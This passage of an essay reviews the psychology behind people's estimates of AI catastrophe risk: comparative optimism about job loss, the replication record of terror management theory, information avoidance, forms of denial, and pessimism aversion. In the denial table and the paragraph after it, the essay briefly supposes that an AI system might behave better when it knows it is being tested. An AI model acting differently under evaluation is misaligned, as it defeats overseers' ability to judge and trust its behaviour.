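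The dispute then moved to neutral events, which people don't care about either way. If people also update more when such an event turns out to be less likely than they thought, the asymmetry may have nothing to do with what they want. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported this pattern. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks and found no asymmetry. Garrett and Sharot also argued that Burton and colleagues' effect appeared clearly only in the first of four experiments. The evidence for either side is weak. Garrett and Sharot's study wasn't preregistered, and when they pooled Burton and colleagues' data, three of four analyses fell just short of statistical significance while the fourth found a clear effect.

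Both sides can accept that people usually rate their own risk of misfortune as below average, and that healthy people in this task usually revise their estimates more after good news about misfortunes than after bad news. They disagree about whether a wish to feel safe causes either result. Anyone who attributes a low p(doom) to "the optimism bias" is relying on the disputed claim that it does.

### Other people's jobs

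Comparative optimism can easily apply to job loss, because AI could replace one worker and spare another. Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at SWPS University in Poland, studied how people there compare their own risk with other people's. According to Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*, they saw the least risk from AI for "you and your close ones," more for someone in the same city, more still for a fellow citizen, and the most for "a person in the world." Women saw more risk than men overall, but the pattern held for both, and across ages and levels of education. Muniak interprets it as unrealistic optimism that protects people's sense of security. But people also know less about distant strangers than about their own families, so the pattern alone doesn't show that they are motivated by a wish to feel safe.

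*Other People’s Problems*, prepared for a sociology conference in August 2026, proposed the name "comparative AI optimism" for the belief that AI mainly threatens others. *Appendix A*, which appears to come from the same project, gives results for 115 people in the music industry and 145 university students. The musicians rated how likely AI was to replace people, from 1 (not at all likely) to 10 (completely likely):

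| Who AI would replace | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Workers across the economy | 6.91 |
| Workers in the music industry | 6.07 |
| People in the respondent's own kind of role | 4.33 |
| The respondent personally | 3.58 |

The large gap between the first and last rows would exist even if nobody were biased. If AI replaces one musician in ten, AI is certain to replace workers in the music industry, but the average musician has only a 10% chance of being replaced. The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, where the gap is only 0.75 points. The survey also missed anyone who had already left the industry because of AI.

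The two questions put to students were more alike. Students rated their agreement that losing academic skills because of AI is a real problem affecting their peers right now (6.83 on average) and that it is affecting them personally (4.84). The gap was about as large when they considered the long term. Students may notice other people's copied essays more easily than the slow decline of their own writing, so this gap too could come from what they see as well as from what they want to be true.

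Many people think AI could take their own job. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) analyzed Latin American surveys from 2017 to 2023, in which 45.6% of respondents agreed that it could, not counting those who strongly agreed, while 29.6% disagreed. In 2018 the question also covered relatives' jobs, which may have raised the figure. *What is Work For?* (2026) separately measured how much 6,224 people in several countries saw AI as a threat to their own jobs and to society. In India, people who actively used AI at work saw more threat to their own jobs than others did, but less to society. Familiarity with AI apparently doesn't always make people feel that their own jobs are safe.

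In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a warning that job losses are close would shake people's optimism (summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Some participants read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no date. Earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three warnings raised concern about unemployment but didn't change policy preferences.

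UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and Menon and Zhang think people may have found it more credible. If people discounted the other forecasts because they seemed implausible, that is ordinary reasoning rather than optimism bias. The experiment also had no group that read good news, so it can't show whether people would have accepted reassurance more readily.

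### When everyone shares the same fate

Comparative optimism, the belief that one is at less risk than other people, can't explain a low estimate of extinction risk, because everyone is equally likely to die in an event that nobody survives. It may still be strong for other risks, as when a worker thinks she is less likely than her colleagues to lose her job.

Comparative optimism, the belief that one is at less risk than others, could matter for smaller disasters. If an AI-made plague were certain to kill a tenth of humanity, people's chances of dying would average 10%. If their own estimates averaged 2%, they would be underrating their danger. Comparative optimism could also affect developers. Five AI companies might each believe that its own system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that each competitor's has a 5% chance. Each would then have a reason to keep building, although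 these beliefs can't all be true. It is a guess that developers think this way, and a survey could check it.

Absolute optimism could still lower people's estimates of extinction risk, but, as with anxiety, nobody can tell whose estimates are wrong without knowing the real risk. Most people in the survey Hedrih described viewed AI's large-scale effects favorably, which would be a bias only if those effects turn out worse than they expect.

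Researchers can score forecasts of AI's abilities within a few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants forecast when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. If 2037 proves far too late, the public will have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but not necessarily out of optimism. Slow progress would comfort someone who dreads AI but disappoint someone who hopes it will cure her mother.

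Biased updating is easier to test because researchers don't need to know the true risk, but the usual task would need changes. Hobbs and colleagues left out events with an average probability below 10%, because estimates need room to move both ways, and many p(doom) estimates are lower than that. Someone who says 2% can lower their estimate by only two points but raise it by 98. Measuring changes in log-odds would help, because a fall from 2% to 1% then counts about as much as a rise from 2% to 4%. Researchers could randomly show people a real expert forecast that is either half or double their own estimate, and compare how far they update in each case.

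The closest existing experiments don't seem to test whether good news about AI changes people's beliefs more than equally strong bad news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich had people read different accounts of AI. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that among more than 10,000 participants, stories of future catastrophe raised concern, although present harms worried people more. Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience also raised its estimates after hearing the case for danger. So people don't simply ignore bad news about AI.

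### Hopeful about oneself, gloomy about the world

People who are optimistic about their own lives may not be optimistic about humanity. In a June 2024 survey by the Polish pollster CBOS, 74% of those who knew the term "artificial intelligence" expected it to raise unemployment. The musicians likewise thought AI was much more likely to replace workers across the economy than to replace the musicians themselves. Some of this contrast comes from the questions, since unemployment can rise a lot while most people keep their jobs. Still, people often seem more pessimistic about society than about themselves.

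Extinction is both a personal misfortune and a disaster for society, so it isn't obvious which habit would apply. Someone who pictures her own death may think, as she does about heart attacks and divorce, that it probably won't happen to her, while someone thinking about the state of the world may expect the worst. The tendency to overestimate the likelihood of severe outcomes, which Harris and colleagues observed, would also raise p(doom), since extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be.

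Researchers could test for optimism bias by asking a random half of a sample for the chance that AI will kill everyone alive in 2050. They would ask the other half for the chance that they themselves will be alive in 2050 and AI will then kill them along with everyone else. The second probability should be slightly lower, because some people will die of other causes before then. If young, healthy people gave a much lower answer to the second question, optimism about their own lives would be affecting their view of extinction.

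## Fear of death and terror management theory

People who expect AI to kill everyone within their lifetime also expect to die themselves, so fear of death is an obvious possible reason for dismissing the danger. The campaign group PauseAI says that people dislike thinking about their own death and have ways of coping with bad news. Six of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied similarly argued that researchers and institutions deny the danger or keep quiet about it because it unsettles them. Terror management theory is the best-known psychological account of how fear of death affects belief. Hundreds of experiments seemed to support it, but its central finding has held up poorly in large replications.

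### How a culture might protect people from fear

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that knowing we will die would be unbearable without some comfort, and that culture helps by letting people feel part of something that doesn't die. In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed this idea into terror management theory.

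In terror management theory, people have two main protections against the fear of death. The first is a cultural worldview, which *Infodemic*, a study of death-related thoughts and news-sharing, defines as shared beliefs about life, standards of behavior, and a promise of immortality for people who meet those standards. The second is self-esteem, the sense that one is meeting those standards. Later versions of the theory added close relationships as a third.

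The promised immortality can be literal, as in heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic, where part of a person's life continues in something that outlasts her. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* gives the example of having a park named after one's family. Children can also provide symbolic immortality because they connect a person to the future, as *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* explains. Dana has a daughter, and she may also like to think that the school will still be there after her own death.

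The theory makes three main claims, and evidence for one of them isn't automatically evidence for the others:

- The anxiety-buffer hypothesis is that people with secure self-esteem, or a secure faith in their worldview, feel less anxious when something threatens them.
- The mortality salience hypothesis is that reminding people of their own death makes them defend their worldview more strongly. They should warm to people who share it and turn against people who attack it.
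- The death-thought accessibility hypothesis is that undermining someone's worldview or self-esteem brings thoughts of death closer to the surface.

Explanations of AI risk beliefs rely mostly on the mortality salience hypothesis because it predicts that fear of death changes what people think about other subjects.

### Two defenses and a delay

According to the theory, people handle thoughts of death differently depending on whether they are aware of them. When Dana reads Hubinger's warning, she consciously thinks about dying and tries to get rid of the thought. She might tell herself that ten years is a long time, or close the browser. Psychologists call this a proximal defense. *Memento Mori* gives the more ordinary example of people becoming more optimistic about their health.

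An hour later, Dana is doing the school accounts and has forgotten the warning, but thoughts of death are still just outside her awareness. The theory predicts a distal defense, in which she becomes more attached to whatever makes her life seem lasting and valuable, even if it has nothing to do with AI. She might feel prouder of her country, or be harsher with a colleague who criticizes the school. Because this reaction should appear only after people stop thinking about death, many experimenters give participants an unrelated task between reminding them of death and measuring their reaction.

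In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) ran a version of the standard experiment with 101 Norwegian psychology students. A computer randomly assigned each student to write about death or about toothache. The death group described their thoughts and feelings about death, and what they expected to happen when they died and afterwards. Toothache is unpleasant too, so a difference between the groups should come from thinking about death in particular. All the students then spent about five minutes identifying the color of printed words. Later they read an essay praising Norway and another criticizing it, and rated each essay and its author.

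Contrary to the theory's prediction, the death group did not prefer the patriotic essay by a wider margin. Neither did the death group in a second, online experiment with 784 Americans, more than 17 times the typical sample size in this field. An earlier review had estimated the average effect of death reminders at 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad also suspected that patriotism was a poor measure, because a threatened person may simply become hostile to outsiders. They therefore had the Norwegian students rate two more essays, one for and one against protecting democratic rights after a terrorist attack. Democratic rights are a mainstream value in Norway, so the theory predicts that people reminded of death will defend them too. The reminder made no difference to those ratings either.

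### Many Labs 4 and who should count

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) was a much larger attempt, with about 2,200 participants at 21 American labs. Participants imagined either their own death or watching television, then judged a pro-American and an anti-American author. Some labs followed a procedure that experts on the theory had approved, while others designed their own, so the project could test whether expert advice helps. Neither approach reproduced the effect. The main analysis in the paper's final version, published in 2022, covered about 1,550 participants in 17 labs after exclusions and estimated the effect at 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval −0.03 to 0.17). Klein and colleagues concluded that either the original finding was a false positive or the conditions it needs are unknown or no longer exist.

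Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that the team had not followed its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each lab. When they dropped the smaller labs, they found a significant effect. The experts also had a theoretical reason to exclude some participants. An essay praising America supports the worldview of someone who identifies with America, but perhaps not that of a student from abroad, so the experts thought the effect might appear only among white participants born in the United States, or only among those who also identified strongly with the country.

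When several exclusion rules are reasonable, a researcher can end up choosing the combination that gives the answer she prefers. To address this, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, analyzed all 45 distinct sets of participants that the rules produced. For each set, they compared how well the data fitted an effect of death reminders and no effect. In 43 of the 45 sets, the data fitted "no effect" better. The other two sets included fewer than half of the participants and favored an effect only weakly, by 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. In a set of 2,211 people, the data fitted "no effect" about ten times better than they fitted a positive effect of the same size in every lab.

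The critics' preferred rules give the theory its best chance. Hoogeveen and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.08 for the 699 people at labs that were large enough and used the approved procedure. The estimate was 0.14 for the 378 of them who were white and American-born, and 0.18 for the 225 who also identified strongly with America. The theory predicts this kind of increase, but the interval around the last estimate ran from −0.12 to 0.49, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The rules that best fit the theory left only about a tenth of the participants, too few to settle the question.

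### Eight hundred studies

One failed replication, however large, may not seem like much against hundreds of successes. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues examined between 643 and 825 studies in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025). A simple average would be misleading, because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. They therefore used several methods that try to correct for the missing studies, and the methods disagreed. Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, gives the main results in *R.I.P Terror Management* and *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*:

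| Method | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on precision | The effect a study with no random error would find | −0.11 standard deviations |
| Selection model | The average effect, after estimating how many non-significant results are missing | 0.36 standard deviations |
| P-curve | The chance that a study with a significant result would succeed if repeated exactly | 25% |
| Z-curve | The same chance | 19% |
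| Z-curve | The average chance of a significant result across all studies, including unpublished ones | 8% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that real effects underlie some of the studies, but that many individual findings may be spurious. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations. A typical past study had 28 people in each group, which gives it only about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Groups of 200, which Chen and colleagues recommend, would raise the chance to about 96%.

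The figure of 0.37 is also more than twice the upper limit in Many Labs 4. So the effect, if it exists, is probably smaller than Chen and colleagues suggest, at least for American students judging patriotic essays.

Ulrich Schimmack, who writes Replication Index and helped develop z-curve, judges the same evidence more harshly. Z-curve measures how far published results lie above the threshold for significance. Many should be far above it if researchers are studying strong effects, but most should fall just above it if the effects are weak or absent and only lucky studies are published. In his own version of the analysis, the average study had an 11% chance of a significant result, with an interval from 5% to 21%. Significance tests give a positive result 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the data can't rule out that every significant finding was a false positive.

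They don't show that every finding was a false positive either. Fifteen studies had results too strong for chance or selective reporting to explain, although Schimmack points out that mistakes or fraud could have produced them.

His other criticisms concern the positive estimate from the selection model. In *To Model or Not to Model Nonsignificant Results in Meta-Analyses?*, he shows that it falls from about 0.35 to −0.34 once the model allows journals to be more reluctant to publish results that go against the theory than weak results in its favor. The estimate is weak evidence if changing one assumption can reverse its sign. He also claims that someone entered *F* statistics as if they were *t* statistics when calculating the effect sizes. When a study compares two groups, *F* = *t*², so a *t* of 3 would be entered as 9, making the effect look about three times too big. Using the data that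 Chen and colleagues had coded separately for z-curve, he estimates an average effect of 0.12 to 0.17. His posts haven't been peer-reviewed, but this range fits Many Labs 4 better than 0.37 does.

### Coffee or coffin

Another study from the same year was somewhat more favorable to the theory. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether a death reminder brings death to mind, using 3,447 students at 22 labs in 11 countries. Students wrote about either death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word puzzle, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel. One version of the puzzle contained 25 incomplete words, six of which could become words about death. For instance, COFF _ _ could be "coffee" or "coffin."

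On average, students who had written about death completed 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain. So a reminder can bring death to mind, but only slightly.

The result doesn't show that reminders of death make people defend their worldview. The theory requires both that the reminder brings death to mind and that having death in mind makes people defend their worldview, and Rife and colleagues tested only the first. Writing about almost any subject probably makes related words come to mind more easily. Students who wrote about dental pain might think of the word "drill" more quickly, but that wouldn't be evidence that dental pain makes people defend their worldview.

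The reminder's small effect on death-related thoughts limits how much it can raise patriotism through them. If a reminder raises such thoughts by *a* standard deviations, and each standard deviation of them raises patriotism by *b*, the reminder raises patriotism by *a* × *b*. Scores on the puzzle had a standard deviation of roughly one word, so *a* is about 0.17. Even if death-related thoughts predicted patriotism perfectly (*b* = 1), the effect on patriotism would be only 0.17, far below the 0.82 in the older review. With a more realistic *b* of 0.3, it would be 0.05, which hardly any experiment could detect. The puzzle is a crude measure and may miss much of what people are thinking, so the real *a* could be larger. The students also took part during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when those writing about their teeth may have been thinking about death anyway.

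The experiment also counts against the two-stage defense, in which people first suppress thoughts of death and the thoughts return once they are distracted. If that happened, students who read about the hotel should have completed more death-related words. They completed 0.2 fewer on average, which ordinary forgetting would explain.

### What extinction would take away

Suppose the theory is right. An ordinary death would leave Dana's symbolic immortality intact, because her daughter would remember her and the school would carry on. *Investigating the Role of Normative Support in Atheists' Perceptions of Meaning* describes this kind of permanence as a lasting legacy by which people are remembered. Extinction would destroy Dana's family and culture too, leaving nobody to remember her. The prospect of extinction therefore threatens her life and also removes what was supposed to console her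 for losing it.

Literal immortality, unlike a legacy, doesn't depend on anyone surviving on Earth. Among people equally convinced that AI could kill everyone, those who believe in an afterlife should therefore find the idea less threatening than those who rely on a legacy. *God or the Machine?* studied religiosity and anxiety about AI among 1,021 Chileans, but general anxiety about AI can have many causes besides the loss of a legacy.

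A survey of the British public by Schubert and colleagues fits this reasoning badly. If people draw comfort from the survival of their culture, they should think human extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, because extinction would leave no culture behind. Yet only 23% of respondents found extinction uniquely bad. Most don't seem to notice that extinction would take away their legacy, though they might still draw unconscious comfort from it.

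Terror management theory gives two reasons why fear of death might make people dismiss AI risk. People who are consciously thinking about the danger may push it out of mind, and people who find lasting value in technological progress may defend that worldview against anyone who calls the technology deadly. For example, the theory predicts that Dana's brother-in-law, who has an AI start-up, will be more hostile to people who warn about AI after his uncle's funeral, even if the uncle died of a stroke. He may also hope that AI will help him live longer.

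The same fear could make someone else more alarmed about AI. Suppose Dana's friend Priya volunteers for a campaign to stop companies from building superhuman AI. She believes preventing extinction is the most valuable thing a person can do, and the campaign may make her feel significant. If Priya had been at the same funeral, the theory predicts that she would have come home more committed to the campaign and less patient with people like the brother-in-law. Extinction would still destroy everything she hopes to leave behind, but working to prevent it lets her feel she is helping to protect something larger than herself.

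### Whether the theory rules anything out

If a reminder of death lowers someone's p(doom), a defender of terror management theory can say that the person pushed the danger away. If it raises their p(doom), the defender can say that they were defending a worldview in which AI is dangerous, and if nothing changes, that strong self-esteem protected them. An explanation that fits all three results equally well explains little about any of them. Sætrevik and Sjåstad cite critics who say, for similar reasons, that the theory can't be proved wrong.

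Some researchers propose that people reminded of death follow whichever social norm they have in mind. *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?* combined 64 results on this proposal and found an effect of 0.34. After corrections for publication bias and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. If norms did have this influence, a defender of terror management theory could explain almost any change in p(doom) by choosing a suitable norm afterwards.

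Researchers can avoid this problem by committing to a prediction in advance. They could recruit AI enthusiasts and AI risk campaigners and measure each person's worldview first. A random half of each group would then write about death, and the rest about toothache. After a delay, everyone would give their p(doom). The theory should predict that the reminder of death pushes the two groups further apart, lowering the enthusiasts' estimates and raising the campaigners'. If both groups moved the same way by the same amount, or if the reminder had no effect, the theory would have failed as an explanation of AI risk beliefs.

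To have an 80% chance of detecting the split, the experiment would need about 230 people if a reminder moves each group by 0.37 standard deviations, and about 6,400 if it moves them by 0.07, the Many Labs 4 estimate. The smaller effect would also hardly matter. If estimates varied as much as they do in the AI Impacts survey, it would move a campaigner's estimate from 10% to about 12%.

### Tests involving AI

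There seems to be no published experiment in which people were reminded of death and then asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Related research includes a 2005 paper by Karl MacDorman, cited in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014), on mortality salience and the uncanny valley, the unease people feel when a robot looks almost human. But people can find a robot's face unsettling without believing that AI could cause human extinction. *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety and Existential Anxieties* (Ermut, 2024), a Turkish master's thesis, found no significant relationship between attitudes to AI and existential anxieties. This is weak evidence against a link between fear of death and beliefs about AI risk, since someone can like using AI and still think it might kill them.

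Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience gives a hint about the conscious stage. They had just heard an argument that AI would kill them, so their urge to push away thoughts of death should have been strong, yet their median estimate of the risk rose. However, they had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the people most inclined to push the thought away probably stayed home.

It isn't clear that warnings about AI make people think about death. *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts* (Leung et al., 2024) discusses research that treats pandemics and terrorist attacks as real-life death reminders, and a warning of extinction might work the same way. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving some people Hubinger's warning and others an article about AI and unemployment, followed by the word puzzle. If both groups wrote "coffee" equally often, there would be little reason to expect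 the warning to set off the defenses the theory describes.

Dana could still close the browser because she hates the thought of dying. Most people don't want to die, and that alone could make them reluctant to read about extinction. This explanation doesn't require symbolic immortality, a delay, or any change in how people feel about their country, so it could be true even if terror management theory is wrong.

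## Avoidance, denial and silence

Someone who stops reading halfway through Hubinger's warning about AI may find it too upsetting, run out of time or think the argument is weak. Psychologists and economists distinguish between these reasons, but campaigners who worry about AI are often tempted to call them all denial. Most of the evidence for the distinction concerns medical tests, smoking and climate change.

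### Paying not to know

In standard economics, information is valuable only if it helps someone make a better decision, so nobody should refuse free information unless ignorance gives them an advantage, as it sometimes does in a negotiation. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews many cases in which people refuse it anyway. Investors, for example, avoid looking at their portfolios when the stock market is down. The paper reserves the term "active information avoidance" for cases in which people know that the information exists and would decline it even if it were free.

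By that definition, someone who has never heard the case for AI catastrophe isn't avoiding it, and neither is someone who skips a hundred-page report to spend the evening with her children. Economists call it rational inattention when people skip information to save time for other things. A person who reads the case and rejects it has faced the information, even if she is wrong. Her disbelief is harder to distinguish from avoidance if she looks for flaws only in the arguments that frighten her, which Golman and colleagues also count as avoidance.

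Joshua Tasoff and Ananda Ganguly ran an experiment in which some people gave up money to avoid learning whether they had herpes. According to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014), they recruited 194 sexually active people aged 18 to 25, taught them about the two types of herpes simplex virus, and drew their blood. Anyone who refused a test gave up $10. Golman and colleagues report that 5% gave up the money to avoid the test for type 1, and 16% for type 2, which most participants considered more serious. The university's early announcement gave 7% and 12%, but the published paper, *Fantasy and Dread*, reports that people were three times as likely to avoid the more feared test. Participants had already given blood, so refusing a test spared them no pain. A few may have had a strategic reason, such as being able to tell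 a partner honestly that they didn't know whether they were infected.

Still, about 84% took even the more frightening test, and fear explains only some of the refusals outside the laboratory. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had been tested, 18% never came back for the result, and 23% of that group said they had been afraid to get it. So only about 4% of the people tested said fear had kept them away. Others may have been afraid without saying so, but some had presumably forgotten or found the trip inconvenient.

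Golman and colleagues also discuss a model by the economist Botond Kőszegi, in which people get pleasure or distress from their beliefs about their own health. People in the model are less likely to seek a diagnosis when the possible disease is more serious, but they don't avoid one for a completely curable disease. If people treat AI the same way, those who suspect that a catastrophe is likely and impossible to prevent should be the most reluctant to read about it. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at one in a thousand has little reason to dread another article. Avoidance could explain that estimate only if the person began avoiding the subject before settling on it.

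People also avoid information that ought to comfort them. In experiments from the 1960s, participants listened to speeches through static, which they could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one affirming it. Nonsmokers did the opposite, although the claim that smoking is harmless gave them no reason to fear for their health. In a later experiment, people who firmly believed in climate change revised their forecasts of warming more when the news was worse than expected than when it was better. The worse news confirmed what they already thought. A campaigner against AI might likewise skip a reassuring paper because it could make years of effort look unnecessary.

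Curiosity can work in the same direction. Tasoff and Ganguly also gave their participants an envelope with a 10% chance of containing $100. Participants could open it free in about half an hour or pay 50 cents to open it immediately, and nearly 43% paid. When the possible prize was $10, only 17% paid. The information was equally useless, but the bigger prize was more exciting to think about. Someone who finds the end of the world exciting may read every new warning for a similar reason.

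### Denying the fact, its meaning, or what it demands

The sociologist Stanley Cohen, who grew up in South Africa under apartheid and later investigated torture in Israel, wanted to know how people could be aware of terrible things and carry on as if they weren't. In *States of Denial*, Cohen (2001) distinguished three forms of denial. In literal denial, a person rejects the fact itself, for example by claiming that there was no massacre. In interpretive denial, she accepts that something happened but gives it another meaning, as officials do when they call torture "moderate physical pressure." In implicatory denial, she accepts both the fact and its usual meaning but not that she must respond, such as when a passenger sees a mugging on the underground and tells himself that it has nothing to do with him.

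The table gives invented examples of how people might talk about AI in each of these ways. It includes resistance to both bad news and good news, because Cohen's categories apply equally well to either.

| Form of denial | Resisting a warning about AI | Resisting good news about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "No serious researcher thinks AI could kill everyone." | "No safety method has ever worked." |
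| Interpretive | "They only say that to advertise how powerful their products are." | "It only behaved well because it knew it was being tested." |
| Implicatory | "It may well kill us all, but that's not my problem." | "The danger has halved, but I see no reason to change my plans." |

The first statement about warnings is false, since Hubinger and Christiano are serious researchers. Several of the others could be true. A company might benefit from making its product sound powerful, and an AI system might behave better during a test. Cohen accepts that denials can be correct and sincere, and he thinks implicatory denial can be justified, for example because it might be quite stupid to try to stop a mugging. So an observer can't tell from the wording alone whether someone is failing to face reality.

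Cohen also points out that accusing someone of denial assumes she at least partly knows what she is denying. He mostly studied events that had already happened and left witnesses, documents and bodies. Nobody has witnessed an AI catastrophe, and someone who puts its probability at 0.5% disagrees with Hubinger about a forecast. She could be in denial about the fact that researchers have issued warnings. But anyone who calls her 0.5% denial is claiming that she secretly believes the probability is higher, and needs some evidence for that, such as plans that only make sense if she expects a disaster.

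Implicatory denial is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require anyone to know the true risk. Many people tell pollsters that AI is likely to destroy humanity but carry on with their work as usual. Norgaard studied a town where people treated climate change in much the same way.

### A warm winter in Bygdaby

The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent a year, from 2000 to 2001, in a rural Norwegian community she calls Bygdaby. The snow came two months late that winter, and people barely mentioned climate change in conversation, according to a review from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Local and national newspapers explicitly linked the warm weather to global warming. Yet residents didn't write letters to the editor, pressure politicians or cut their use of fossil fuels, according to Penguin Random House's summary of her book, *Living in Denial*.

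In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard describes people who knew about climate change and cared about it. One woman, Vigdis, was often afraid when she thought about melting ice and floods, but she had to make herself sit down and think about them. Ingrid, a high school student, told Norgaard that "you have the knowledge, but you live in a completely different world." Norgaard calls this a double reality, a phrase she adapted from Lifton, who had written about the double life of people who know that nuclear weapons could kill them at any moment but carry on with their routines.

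Norgaard thinks residents kept the two realities apart by following unwritten rules. In an article on denial, she groups these rules into norms of attention, emotion and conversation. Residents were supposed to pay attention to local problems they could manage, control their feelings and sound optimistic. Her book describes the emotional expectations as particularly strong for men, teachers and public figures. A teacher who privately despaired about the climate might feel obliged to be cheerful in front of her pupils. Sociologists call this effort to feel, or appear to feel, what a situation requires "emotion management." Residents could also avoid spoiling an evening by steering conversation toward safer subjects. *Understanding Climate Denial*, a summary of Norgaard's research, lists fear, guilt and vulnerability among the feelings people avoided by staying off the subject of climate change.

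Norgaard calls this denial *socially organized* because she believes that people learn from one another what to ignore, rather than each avoiding the same unpleasant thought independently. She draws on the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that communities teach their members what deserves attention, and that tact sometimes requires people to pretend they haven't noticed something. In a lecture that Smith (2012) reported, Norgaard said that the failure to engage is "active and collectively produced."

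Silence about AI risk could sustain itself. Suppose that 12 of the 20 people who use the staff room at Dana's school are seriously worried about AI. Each would bring it up if she thought at least five of the others were worried too, but she can only judge by what they say. Since nobody has mentioned it, all 12 conclude that they are nearly alone and talk about football instead. They keep quiet only to avoid an awkward moment, which is a weaker and more ordinary motive than wanting to avoid the thought of extinction.

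Norgaard's fieldwork is good evidence of how people in one town talked, but she had no similar town with different norms to compare it with, so it is hard to tell how much the norms contributed to residents' inaction. Ingrid suggested another reason when she said that many people think they can't do anything about climate change. Someone who believes that may see no use in discussing the ice and talk about football instead.

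### Whether people are silent about AI

The extinction warnings now in the mainstream news don't rule out socially organized denial about AI. Bygdaby's newspapers also covered climate change, so media coverage of a danger doesn't show that people discuss it or act on it.

Some survey results resemble what Norgaard observed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) discusses polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation, which studies and campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Internet searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low. These figures come from well before the warnings of September 2026, and people may have searched and worried more since. Even at the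 time, people could have ranked AI low because they thought catastrophe unlikely or had more immediate worries, such as a relative in hospital.

Denial is harder to establish with AI than with climate change. The people of Bygdaby could see bare ground where there should have been snow, and they accepted the scientific explanation for it. AI specialists contradict each other in public, so a person who carries on as usual may simply agree with Xing or Khlaaf. People also don't seem to be entirely silent, since some tell their therapists about their fears. To find out whether unwritten rules keep AI out of ordinary conversation, someone would have to listen to people at dinner and in staff rooms for a year, as Norgaard did. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of AI.

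Some testimony suggests that specialists have kept quiet about their worries. The AI researcher Jeff Clune once said that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Such pressure would have made the field look calmer than it was. Hubinger could publicly give a risk estimate above 10% while working at Anthropic, so the pressure has presumably eased, at least in some places. Elsewhere it could now favor alarm, and a researcher whose colleagues are worried may hesitate to say that she puts the risk at 0.1%.

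### Pessimism aversion

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses the term "pessimism aversion" in *The Coming Wave* (2023) for the tendency to look away from dark possibilities because facing them is frightening. He thinks it usually comes from people in secure and powerful positions.

*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) defines AI pessimism aversion as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. Christian Montag and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure this tendency and gave it to an international sample of 543 people. People's scores overlapped strongly with their answers to single questions about how positive or negative their attitudes to AI were.

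This overlap makes it doubtful that the questionnaire measures anything besides liking AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores have a correlation of 0.6 with a single question about positive attitudes. Random error in people's answers makes correlations look smaller than they are. If 80% of the variation in the questionnaire and 60% of the variation in the single question is real, the correlation between what they measure is

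0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.87.

At that level, few people would like AI without being "pessimism averse," or the other way around. Someone who likes AI because she avoids bad news about it would get much the same score as someone who has read the bad news and disagrees with it. Calling a view *overly* optimistic also assumes that we know the true risk.

The overlap also affects the study's other results. People who feel in control of their lives had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of this link. But if pessimism aversion and positive attitudes are nearly the same thing, that result would follow almost automatically. Montag and colleagues had also thought that people who dislike risk might score lower on pessimism aversion, since AI's future is so uncertain, but they found practically no relationship. A better measure would record what people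 do, such as whether they decline a free article about AI's dangers.

### What campaigners claim

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* claims that most people first respond to the idea of AI catastrophe with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after they have thought about it for a long time. It suggests that people call concern about AI a cult or a marketing trick mainly because these explanations are comforting.

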